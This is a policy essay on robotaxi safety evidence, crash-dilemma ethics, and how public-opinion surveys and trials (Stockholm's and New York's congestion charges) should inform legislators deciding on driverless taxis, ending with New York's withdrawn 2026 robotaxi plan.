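The IIHS study of Waymo's robotaxis, published in July 2026, is the best independent evidence so far. Companies have had to report even minor crashes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was about a third of the human rate.

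With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Results also differed by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven much less, it had 4% more. A law that required robotaxis to be twice as safe as human drivers would have allowed Waymo in Phoenix but not in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may be partly due to inconsistencies in deciding which crashes count as police-reportable.

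Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The same company's cars are about three, six or twenty times as safe as human drivers, depending on the kind of crash. A statute that requires cars to be "safer than a human driver" without naming the kind of crash lets the regulator or the company choose which kind to count.

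Waymo's researchers have published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, but some of the choices affect the results. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The 95% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

Both comparisons also leave things out. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people on board to injure. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

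Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla announced this distance in July 2026 as a safety record. At the human rate in the IIHS study, an average driver would have about 1.5 police-reportable crashes in 380,000 miles, and roughly a one-in-five chance of having none. Tesla's record would therefore be too short to distinguish its cars from ordinary drivers, even if "notable" were clearly defined.

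Deaths are harder still to compare, because they are so rare. If a fleet has had no fatal crash, the distance it must drive to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below the human one is:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) / human fatality rate

*Certified Control* (2021) puts the required distance at 275 million miles with no fatal crashes, based on a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has nearly driven that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. A comparison that ignores fault has to count that crash. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one fatal crash and about 580 million with two. No company could drive that far before a regulator let its cars onto the road, so a law can't require companies to prove a reduction in deaths first.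 It can require a reduction in injury crashes at the permit stage and a review of deaths later.

On injury crashes, Waymo already meets the standard of four to five times as safe. Yet in YouGov's May 2026 poll, more Americans opposed driverless taxis in their town than supported them. Many of them may not know the figures or may not believe the company. In any case, meeting a threshold taken from a survey doesn't guarantee public support.

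### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

An average crash rate doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to move closer to an oncoming truck, so its software has to weigh one person's risk against another's. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) proposes limiting the risk of any single manoeuvre and letting the car exceed that limit only if it has no other option. The current safety of human driving would be a first guide for setting the limit.

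Research on public attitudes has concentrated on a much rarer and more dramatic case. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in all. In one scenario, a car could either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. About 76% of respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice the passenger. When only one pedestrian was at risk, 23% approved of this.

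Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths, but were reluctant to buy one. Asked to imagine themselves on board with a family member, they put their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both at 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that protected its passengers. They also disapproved of a law that would make cars minimise deaths. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 to 21 if the government imposed the rule. The researchers warned that the rule could increase deaths overall if it put people off safer cars.

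Economists would call this a social dilemma, because everyone is better off if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer prefers a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems with a mandate, as they do with vaccination for schoolchildren, but the respondents rejected a mandate for cars. A legislator who saw only the 76% would expect such a law to be popular, when it might not be.

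The purchase problem matters less for robotaxis, because passengers choose only a ride and the company can apply one policy to its whole fleet. It also isn't clear that crash dilemmas deter many people. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) lists them as an obstacle, alongside overreactions to accidents and the opacity of the software. But it also reports that when Pew asked people that year why they wouldn't ride in a driverless vehicle, 42% mentioned a lack of trust and 30% mentioned safety. Most people seem to worry that the car will make a mistake, not that it will deliberately sacrifice them.

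### The Moral Machine

In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues, including the three researchers behind the dilemma surveys, reported the results of a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw 13 pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes. In each they chose between two groups, one of which the car would kill. The groups differed in nine respects:

- whether they were humans or pets
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
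- how many there were
- age
- sex
- fitness
- social status
- whether they were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It varied these features at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, choosing the young about three times out of four. They also tended to favour women, fit people and people of high status, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

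The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries that included Japan and China, and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America. A carmaker that followed local opinion would therefore have to program its cars to give older people less protection in some countries than in others.

The sample consisted of people who had heard about the website and wanted to play. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. As with tweets, collecting a huge number of decisions doesn't make the sample representative. Young players may well have been more inclined to spare the young. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee that the sample matched each country's population.

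The pictures were also far from real driving. They gave everyone's age and occupation and left no doubt about who would die. In a real emergency, the software has a rough estimate of where people are and how hard the car can brake, and braking is nearly always the right choice. The results are better evidence of how people value lives than of what to program.

### Germany's rule against choosing victims

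A year before the Moral Machine results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated driving. One of them allows automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 forbids any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

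Rule 9 has a background in German constitutional law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, ruling that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. Germany wrote part of rule 9 into its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which bars the software from weighing lives by personal characteristics.

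The second-strongest preference in the Moral Machine results, for sparing larger groups, is compatible with the commission's permission to reduce injuries in general. The preference for sparing the young directly contradicts rule 9. Awad and colleagues thought policymakers should know how strong this preference was, because policymakers would have to defend equal treatment after a car had killed a child to spare an adult. They did not argue that governments should give in to the preference.

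Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the Moral Machine had exaggerated the conflict by making visitors choose between the two groups. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, many people chose it, including when the groups differed in age or sex. On this evidence, the public may be much closer to rule 9 than the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions suggested.

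Awad and colleagues replied that visitors to their site could express a belief in equality without a separate button for it. Someone who ignored age could decide every case on other grounds, such as never letting the car swerve, and would then spare the young and old equally often. They also argued that the two methods measure different things, since people asked directly about equality may give the answer that sounds right.

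Their reply shows that people's choices favored the young, but not that people want the software to do the same. Suppose 60% of people believe in equal treatment, but save the child when a website makes them choose who dies. The forced choices will show a strong preference for children, which is real in the sense that those people do feel worse about the child's death. Yet most of them would vote for rule 9. Bigman and Gray's question is better for a legislator writing a rule, because a law can provide for equal treatment.

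### When opinion should decide

The debate over how much weight such answers deserve is part of an older dispute about risk. In 1993 Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that public alarm pushes American regulators to spend huge sums on tiny dangers and neglect larger ones. He proposed that a small group of expert civil servants, protected from political pressure, set priorities across agencies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued that people frightened by a vivid danger tend to ignore how unlikely it is. He wanted regulators to compare costs and benefits, and to respond to people's considered values but not their factual mistakes.

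The psychologist Paul Slovic drew a different lesson from surveys of how people rate dangers. In work he summarised in 1987, two groups of laypeople ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths per year. Laypeople also considered whether a danger was new, voluntary, controllable or able to kill many people at once. Slovic concluded that the public can be wrong about the numbers and still be right that death counts leave out something important.

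If someone opposes robotaxis because they believe the cars crash more often than human drivers, the Waymo data contradict that belief, and a legislator who deferred to it would be voting for more injuries. But a pedestrian who knows the figures may still reasonably object to being exposed to the cars for a company's profit. Laypeople's concern about many deaths at once is also reasonable, because a faulty software update could affect a whole fleet at the same time, whereas a drunk driver endangers one street. Past average crash rates are a poor guide to that risk.

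How legislators should use attitude data depends on the kind of question. How often robotaxis injure people is a question of fact, and legislators should answer it from crash reports and mileage, however many people believe otherwise. How large a safety margin to require, and how long to wait for it, is a question of value. Experts have no special authority on it once they have estimated the consequences, so attitude data can properly influence the answer. Surveys would be more useful here if they gave respondents the crash rates and the consequences of delay before asking for a threshold. Whether software may select victims by age is a question of rights. Rule 9 is meant to protect people whom a majority might sacrifice, so a majority's wish to sacrifice them can't be a reason to drop it.

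A single threshold can raise all three kinds of question. Suppose a fleet would cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 70 but raise deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15. Engineers can estimate those numbers. Residents can reasonably disagree about whether 30 fewer deaths overall justify five more among cyclists. The cyclists may also argue that the city has no right to make their journeys more dangerous for the benefit of people in cars, even if most residents approve. Waymo's record doesn't show this conflict, because its cars have had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Another company's cars might create it, and a city would notice only if its rule required separate figures for each group of road users.

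## How opinion changes once a technology is in use

Most people who answer polls about driverless cars have never ridden in one, so they are predicting how they would feel, and such predictions can be badly wrong. The best evidence on how opinion changes with experience comes from road charging, because pollsters questioned residents of a few cities before and after those cities began charging drivers to enter the centre.

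### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce a congestion charge, but the party then agreed to a trial in return for the Greens' support in the national parliament. From January to July 2006, drivers paid to cross a ring around the inner city, and traffic across it fell by about 22%. The charge then stopped, and in September the city voted on whether to bring it back.

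*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on Stockholm's congestion charge. The percentages leave out people who didn't know how they would vote.

| Date | Would vote yes | Status of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% | Planned |
| 2005 | 34% | About to start |
| April 2006 | 53% | In force for four months |
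| September 2006 (actual vote) | 53% | Switched off |
| December 2007 | 65% | Back in force for a few months |
| 2010 | 67% | In force |
| 2011 | 68% | In force |

A politician relying on the 2005 survey would have expected a heavy defeat, but the survey taken during the trial predicted the result almost exactly. The later rise in support is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the county as a whole. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and including them produces a majority against, but only municipalities where polls already showed opposition had arranged a vote.

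The fall in support before the launch is common enough to have a nickname, the "Valley of Political Death", according to Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025). Edinburgh held its referendum before any congestion charge was in force, and a clear majority rejected the plan, according to *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* by the environmental campaign group T&E.

### Why support rose

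Eliasson's analysis of Stockholm's congestion charge casts doubt on the idea that support grew because people saw the benefits. Earlier, in *The Stockholm congestion – charging trial 2006*, Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) had thought that visibly shorter journeys were pivotal. But belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly when it began, and by 2010 had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

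Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. Drivers who paid often were always the least favourable group, but their support rose from 15% to 53%. Support among people without a car also fell and then rose.

Some residents were probably relieved that the problems they had feared, such as overcrowded trains and technical failures, didn't appear. Habit may have mattered more. People tend to resist change, so once the charge was in place, they would tend to resist abolishing it. The referendum also addressed the complaint about the broken promise, and the new centre-right government earmarked the revenue for a motorway bypass, which made the charge look less like an attack on drivers. The share of newspaper articles that were favourable rose from 3% to 42%. Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*,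 found that coverage and opinion changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other.

Eliasson prefers the political explanation, that a moral argument about cars and freedom became a technical one about traffic and revenue. He admits that this is partly speculation. Habit would also produce a rise in support in every group, and the surveys can't separate the two explanations. A comparison with Helsinki and Lyon suggests that having the charge raised support in Stockholm. People in those cities resembled Stockholmers in most of the attitudes that predict support, but their support for a charge was about as low as Stockholm's had been before the trial.

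People did not reliably report how their own opinions had changed. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same year, only 13% said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. People also underestimated how much less they were driving. Private car trips across the ring fell by around 30%, but the reductions people reported added up to only 5% to 10%. Legislators therefore can't make up for a missing survey by asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds.

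The gains also may not last. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a working paper on Stockholm and Gothenburg, reports that support fell slightly after the authorities revised the two systems.

### New York's less certain recovery

In January 2025, New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. Support had fallen before the charge began there too. In a January 2019 Siena poll, 52% of state residents were in favour (Streetsblog NYC, 2019). By December 2024, 29% of voters supported the plan and 51% opposed it (Siena Research Institute, *Hochul Job Approval & Favorability Ratings Up a Little, Remain Negative*, 2024).

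In March, two months after the launch, 33% wanted the charge to remain and 40% wanted it gone, according to Siena Research Institute's *Hochul* (2025). By May the figures were 39% and 41%. The question had changed since December, which may partly explain why the results resemble Stockholm's. In December, Siena asked about Governor Hochul's plan. The March and May question, printed in Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), included Hochul's argument that the charge was working and President Trump's that it was an unfair tax on commuters. Trump was unpopular in the state, so attaching his name to abolition probably increased support for keeping the charge.

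Another poll suggests that the wording mattered a great deal. In March, Siena found that New York City voters favoured keeping the charge by 42% to 35%. In the same week, Quinnipiac University (2025) found city voters opposed to it by 54% to 41%. Even after two months of lower traffic, this was almost the same as Quinnipiac's result seven years earlier, which was 52% to 42% against (Streetsblog NYC, *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing*, 2018).

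Siena's March and May polls used the same wording, so comparing them is a fairer test. Support for keeping the charge rose six points, about as much as chance alone could plausibly produce. The share who wanted to abolish it didn't fall, so the net gain came from people who had been undecided or in the middle.

Asking voters whether they support the charge can give a different result from asking whether it should end. In a February poll for the Partnership for New York City, a business group, voters across the state opposed the charge by 47% to 27%, but 59% said that Trump should allow it to continue. At least 32% therefore wanted it to continue without saying that they supported it. Some may have disliked the disruption of ending it, and others federal interference.

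Officials have good reason to publicise the benefits of a new policy, but they can overstate them. On the first anniversary of Manhattan's congestion charge, the state transport authority announced that traffic was down 11% and pollution in the charging zone was down 22% (MTA, 2026). In August, a city report found that almost none of the measured changes in pollution were statistically significant, according to Spangler (2026). A legislator reviewing the charge should rely on the traffic figures rather than the claimed fall in pollution.

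According to WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later*, the political uproar had largely faded by then. That could mean approval or only a loss of interest. In Stockholm, the share who didn't know how they would vote rose from about 10% to 20% after the referendum, so at least some people there stopped having an opinion.

### American opinion of automated vehicles since 2017

National polls on automated vehicles show no comparable recovery. In October 2025, Gallup repeated questions it had asked in 2018. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 31% expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, up from 19%. But the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%, and the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%.

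The motoring association AAA has asked drivers for longer whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid | Would trust it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

The "unsure" figures for 2022 and 2024 are what remains after the other two answers. Fear appears to have fallen by 23 points between 2017 and 2022, but trust fell as well. Almost no one was unsure in 2017 (Automotive Fleet, *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars*, 2017), while about a quarter were in 2025 (KQAK, *AAA*). A change this large suggests that AAA altered the question or the way it offered the answers. The long-term decline in fear may therefore come mostly from changes to the questionnaire.

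The later surveys are more comparable, and they span the Cruise crash of October 2023 in San Francisco. The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then slipped to 66% in 2024, according to Teslarati (2024). AAA published the 2023 figure in March, seven months before the crash, so there is no sign in these surveys that the crash made drivers across the country more afraid. Fear had, however, risen by ten points around the Uber and Tesla deaths of March 2018. Opinion in San Francisco may have reacted differently, and a brief national reaction could have passed before AAA's next survey. The fall to 61% in 2025 could be chance, since Kelley Blue Book gives that survey a margin of error of 4.4 points.

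A separate annual survey by AAA's research foundation asked the same questions from 2019 to 2025. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis and private driverless cars but more comfortable with automated trains, so the decline didn't extend to all automation. But the analysis included only drivers who knew something about vehicle automation, and in 2019 these may mostly have been enthusiasts. If more sceptical people joined the group as the subject became familiar, comfort could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

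### Two cities with robotaxis

National polls are weak evidence of how people respond to living with automated vehicles, because most Americans don't live with them. San Francisco residents have had them on their streets for years. The San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters there in 2026. According to its article, reprinted in Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. Self-described progressives opposed them by 30% to 25%, while moderates favoured them by 54% to 10%.

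These figures are much more favorable than the national ones, even though they come from the city where the Cruise crash happened. The Chronicle's article concludes that San Franciscans "have come to accept" the cars, but a single poll can't show a change in opinion. San Francisco has many young, well-paid graduates, who are the keenest on the technology everywhere. The question also offered "mixed emotions" as an answer, and some people who chose it would probably have opposed the cars if asked to pick a side.

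Los Angeles also has a robotaxi service, but many residents are wary of automated vehicles. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered automated vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. The insurance institute's study had found that Waymo's cars crashed 71% less often than human drivers in the same city.

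The ranking reversed for harassment and crime. About 23% considered driverless rides safe, compared with 17% for rides with an Uber or Lyft driver, and among women the figures were 21% and 13%. A passenger can tell at once that no stranger is driving, but nobody can see a crash rate. A pedestrian who walks past robotaxis every day for a year will most likely see no crash, whether the cars are three times as safe as human drivers or half as safe. With road charging, by contrast, drivers could notice shorter queues on their own journeys. People may get used to the cars over months without incident, but a video of one crash can outweigh that experience.

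The two cities' results can't be compared directly. The Los Angeles survey covered all adults in a huge county, much of it without robotaxis, and asked about specific dangers. Only 5% of its respondents had used a driverless service in the previous year. The other survey covered registered voters in a compact city and asked for their overall opinion.

### Does riding in one make people comfortable?

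People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than those who haven't. In Pew's February survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala's national survey, which also counted milder comfort, found that 72% of riders and 21% of others would be comfortable riding alone. It also found that 81% of adults knew that companies offered driverless rides, so awareness alone has not made most people comfortable.

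The industry's supporters often attribute the gap between riders and others to experience. An official at AAA Oregon/Idaho said that fears "may quickly subside" once people have tried the technology. Automotive Fleet reported that AAA found in 2016 that owners of cars with semi-automated features were 75% more likely to trust self-driving technology, and that AAA suggested gradual experience could ease apprehension. But people who already trust such features are more likely to buy them.

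The same self-selection could produce the whole gap that Batur and Pendyala found. In this invented example, riding changes nobody's mind:

| | Have ridden | Have not ridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable beforehand | 50 | 195 | 245 |
| Not comfortable beforehand | 20 | 735 | 755 |
| **Total** | **70** | **930** | **1,000** |
| **Share comfortable** | **71%** | **21%** | **25%** |

This only requires comfortable people to be about eight times as likely to take a ride. Differences of that size are plausible. In the real survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college education.

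Riding probably does reassure some people, and these figures are consistent with that. But even if it accounted for the entire 51-point gap, it would have raised comfort among all adults by only about 3.6 points, because riders make up just 7% of adults. That helps to explain why national polls can stay flat while robotaxi riders praise the service.

Differences between cities and changes in the vehicles also make the effect of familiarity hard to isolate. San Francisco was probably more favourable to robotaxis than Los Angeles County before either had them. Respondents in 2018 may have pictured Uber's test cars, while those in 2026 may picture Waymo's, which have driven millions of miles. If opinion improved between those years, better cars could be the reason, whether or not familiarity also had an effect.

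An experiment could isolate the effect of riding. A city would draw 2,000 residents at random and offer half of them, again at random, a free robotaxi ride. Some would refuse, so researchers must compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, and then adjust for how many extra people rode:

effect of riding = difference in comfort between the groups / difference in the share who rode

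In a hypothetical trial, one group is offered a free ride in an automated vehicle and a second group is not. In the first group, 40% take a ride and 33% of the whole group are comfortable with the vehicles afterwards. In the second, the figures are 5% and 26%. Dividing the 7-point difference in comfort by the 35-point difference in ridership gives an estimated effect of 20 percentage points from taking a ride. This estimate applies only to people who would take a ride if offered a free one but not otherwise. People who would refuse any offer might react differently to a ride.

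Such an experiment leaves out people who encounter the cars only on the street. To study them, a state could let a robotaxi company into ten similar towns in random order, and survey the same residents of all ten before and after the company enters the first five. The other five would show how much opinion had changed because of news or better cars. Residents couldn't choose whether to be exposed, but the comparison would miss some of the effect because people travel between towns.

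### Trials, permits and review dates

If opinion before a launch is this unreliable, legislators have reason to approve a limited trial first and decide on wider use later. Stockholm's congestion charge trial had a fixed end date, and the charge stopped before the referendum. A robotaxi law can do the same by making a permit expire on a stated date unless the council votes to renew it.

The trial has to be long enough to measure safety as well as opinion. A fleet of 100 robotaxis driving five million miles in a year would have about 20 police-reportable crashes at the human rate in the insurance institute's study, and about six at Waymo's rate. A year is enough to tell those rates apart. After two months, the expected numbers would be about three and one, too few for the council to compare the rates reliably.

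Under staged permits, a company's permission to add vehicles should depend mostly on its crash record. A fall in pedestrians' comfort is a good reason to hold a hearing, but it shouldn't stop the expansion automatically, because one widely shared video could cause such a fall. Regulators could use the hearing to find out whether people were reacting to a video or to something the cars do every day.

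Review dates also need care, because support may be lowest just before a scheme launches. In June 2024, Governor Hochul halted New York's congestion charge weeks before its planned start, and voters in a Siena poll approved of the halt by 45% to 23%. A review held then would favour cancellation, while one held a year after the launch gives residents time to adjust and officials time to collect data.

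Legislators should include the surveys in the law's timetable and budget from the beginning. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Support in Stockholm rose by 19 points during the trial when measured from 2005, but by only ten when measured from 2004. A city should therefore survey residents when it announces the plan and again just before the launch, so that nobody mistakes a recovery from the dip for new support. It should survey the same people each time, including some who never ride, and also survey people in a similar town without robotaxis.

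### When a trial is hard to reverse

Opponents can fairly object that a trial isn't neutral. If people resist whatever change is proposed, then after a year of robotaxis they will resist removing them, which helps the company. During that year, passengers also sell their cars, taxi drivers leave the trade, and the company gains customers it can ask to write to the council.

Financial commitments can make a policy harder to reverse than people's habits do. Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013 that was to pay for almost half of a large transport package, with the national government paying the rest. In an advisory referendum the following year, about 57% of voters rejected the charge, but the city kept it because the package depended on the revenue.

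Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy because voters will like it later. That reasoning could justify almost any policy that people get used to. A legislator who acts as a delegate, following constituents' views, could hardly accept it, because constituents oppose the policy now. A trustee, who relies on their own judgment, can accept it more easily, but needs a reason to think the policy is good apart from the expected rise in support. For Stockholm's congestion charge, that reason was the fall in traffic. For robotaxis, it would have to be fewer injuries or better transport for people who can't drive.

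A council can stay free to end the service by capping the fleet during the trial, committing none of the permit revenue to long-term projects, and making the company agree in advance that it will receive no compensation if the permit lapses. Before the trial starts, the council should also publish the results that would lead it to end the service, and it shouldn't call the first year a trial if no result would.

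## How opinion entered robotaxi decisions in New York and California

A city can hold a robotaxi trial only if its state allows one. New York's traffic law requires a human driver behind the wheel, so the legislature must change it before any company can run robotaxis there. California's legislature told the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2012 to write the rules for automated vehicles, and a separate commission decides who may carry paying passengers. In both states, drivers, companies, disabled people and city officials told the decision-makers what the public wanted. New York's governor dropped her robotaxi plan within weeks, while California's commissioners approved robotaxis after hours of objections.

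### New York's plan and its test of local support

Governor Kathy Hochul announced her plan in January 2026. The budget bill that contained it, introduced on 21 January, would have authorised for-hire automated vehicles only outside New York City, according to BillTrack50's *NY A10008* (2026). Companies could have applied to run pilots with no human operator on board. According to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026), municipalities would opt in, the state DMV would set the conditions and run the programme, and each selected company would pay $1 million.

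The proposal also required applicants to show local support, as Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead* reported. It let the head of the DMV define that term. In *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), a group of organisations asked the legislature to define it itself, as a resolution by a town board, village board, county legislature or city council.

This was a sensible request, because without a definition the DMV could have accepted a poll the company had paid for, a letter from a mayor or a list of would-be passengers. A council that passes a resolution has to vote in public, and residents can hold its members responsible. A survey would help the council decide how to vote but would not replace the vote. Even with a resolution, a robotaxi that picks someone up in Rochester may drive through several suburbs whose boards never agreed to it.

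### Polls that missed the people affected

The research firm Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report polled 500 New York City residents between 13 and 19 January. According to *Poll: New Yorkers not that interested in hailing a robotaxi* (City & State, 2026), 32% were interested in riding in a robotaxi, including 3% who had already ridden in a self-driving car. The firm also asked whether self-driving taxis should be legal, which is more useful for a legislator to know. 34% thought they should be legal and 45% thought they should be illegal.

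The margin of error for a lead is larger than for a single percentage, because a respondent who moves from one side to the other changes both figures:

margin for a lead = 1.96 × √(deff × (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares on the two sides. If they are 45% and 34% of 500 people, the margin of error for the lead is 7.7 points in a simple random sample and about 9.5 with a design effect of 1.5. The 11-point lead in the sample is larger than both margins, so the lead is probably real, though its true size could be small.

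More seriously, nobody in the poll lived where the plan would have applied. Kevin Schwab of CenterState CEO, a business group in central New York, told Streetsblog Empire State that places outside the city are more spread out and that a service like Waymo could fill gaps in transport there. A Manhattan resident with a subway station nearby has less reason to want such a service. The city poll couldn't show whether upstate opinion was more or less favourable.

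Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, countered that drivers who lost their jobs upstate would come to New York City for work, and that Waymo would never be satisfied with a few cars in Rochester. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had made a similar point from the company's side, saying that launching outside the city would let it "grow more fans", according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. City residents therefore had a stake in the plan, but a poll meant to measure their view of it would have had to describe a service limited to the rest of the state.

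A second poll is harder to identify. WXXI News' *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* stated that a Siena poll released earlier in February had found self-driving cars "deeply unpopular" in New York, but did not give a percentage or the question wording. Siena's regular statewide poll, released on 3 February, has no question about self-driving cars. Siena Research Institute's tables show that the poll covered six of Hochul's proposals, including more money for childcare, tax-free tips and payments to farmers. Support for the six ranged from 56% to 68%.

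WXXI may have meant a different survey, since Siena Research Institute also polls for clients. In January, for example, it surveyed 801 voters for the New York Civil Justice Institute, largely about injury lawyers and insurers. A legislator who hears that something is "deeply unpopular" should ask for the survey question and the figure before repeating the claim.

One more question in Siena's regular poll would have shown whether a clear majority outside New York City, the area the plan covered, supported or opposed it. About 61% of the poll's 802 respondents, or roughly 490 people, lived there. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for that group would have been about 5.4 points, though the sample would have been too small to describe opinion in Buffalo alone. Because pollsters favour familiar subjects, a clause in a budget bill can be proposed and dropped without anyone measuring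 opinion on it.

### The petition and the companies behind the campaigns

In the weeks before the withdrawal, the Independent Drivers Guild collected more than 20,000 signatures for a petition to ban automated vehicle testing and services throughout the city and state. Even if each signature came from a different New Yorker, only about one in 800 adults in the state signed. The petition also went well beyond Hochul's plan, so the total isn't a count of people who opposed the plan. A driver could have signed to keep Waymo out of Manhattan without having a view on Syracuse.

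A legislator could reasonably give weight to the petition signatures as evidence of how strongly drivers felt, while recognising that they didn't show what everyone else thought.

Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, supports the guild. It also helps to fund the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group that criticised Hochul for withdrawing the plan, according to an editor's note on Kachwala's Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Uber's money therefore reached organisations on both sides. The drivers' fears may still be sincere, since the Taxi Workers Alliance, which has fought Uber for years, opposed the plan for the same reason. But when a group claims to speak for drivers or for innovation, a legislator's office should find out who funds it.

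Waymo had lobbied in New York since at least 2019, and SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026) put its spending at around $1.8 million by February. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent about $1.1 million in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, Uber and a group it backs spent more than $15 million, mostly to support Hochul's plan to lower car insurance costs, which succeeded. Two cases can't show that money decided either outcome, but they suggest that Waymo's budget was small by Albany's standards.

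### The withdrawal

On 19 February Hochul removed the plan from her budget. Streetsblog Empire State's *Friday Headlines* explains that she did this in the 30-day amendments, a governor's last chance to change the budget before the legislature responds. Her spokesman, Sean Butler, said that conversations with stakeholders, including some in the legislature, had made clear that "the support was not there to advance this proposal". His statement did not mention any poll or the petition.

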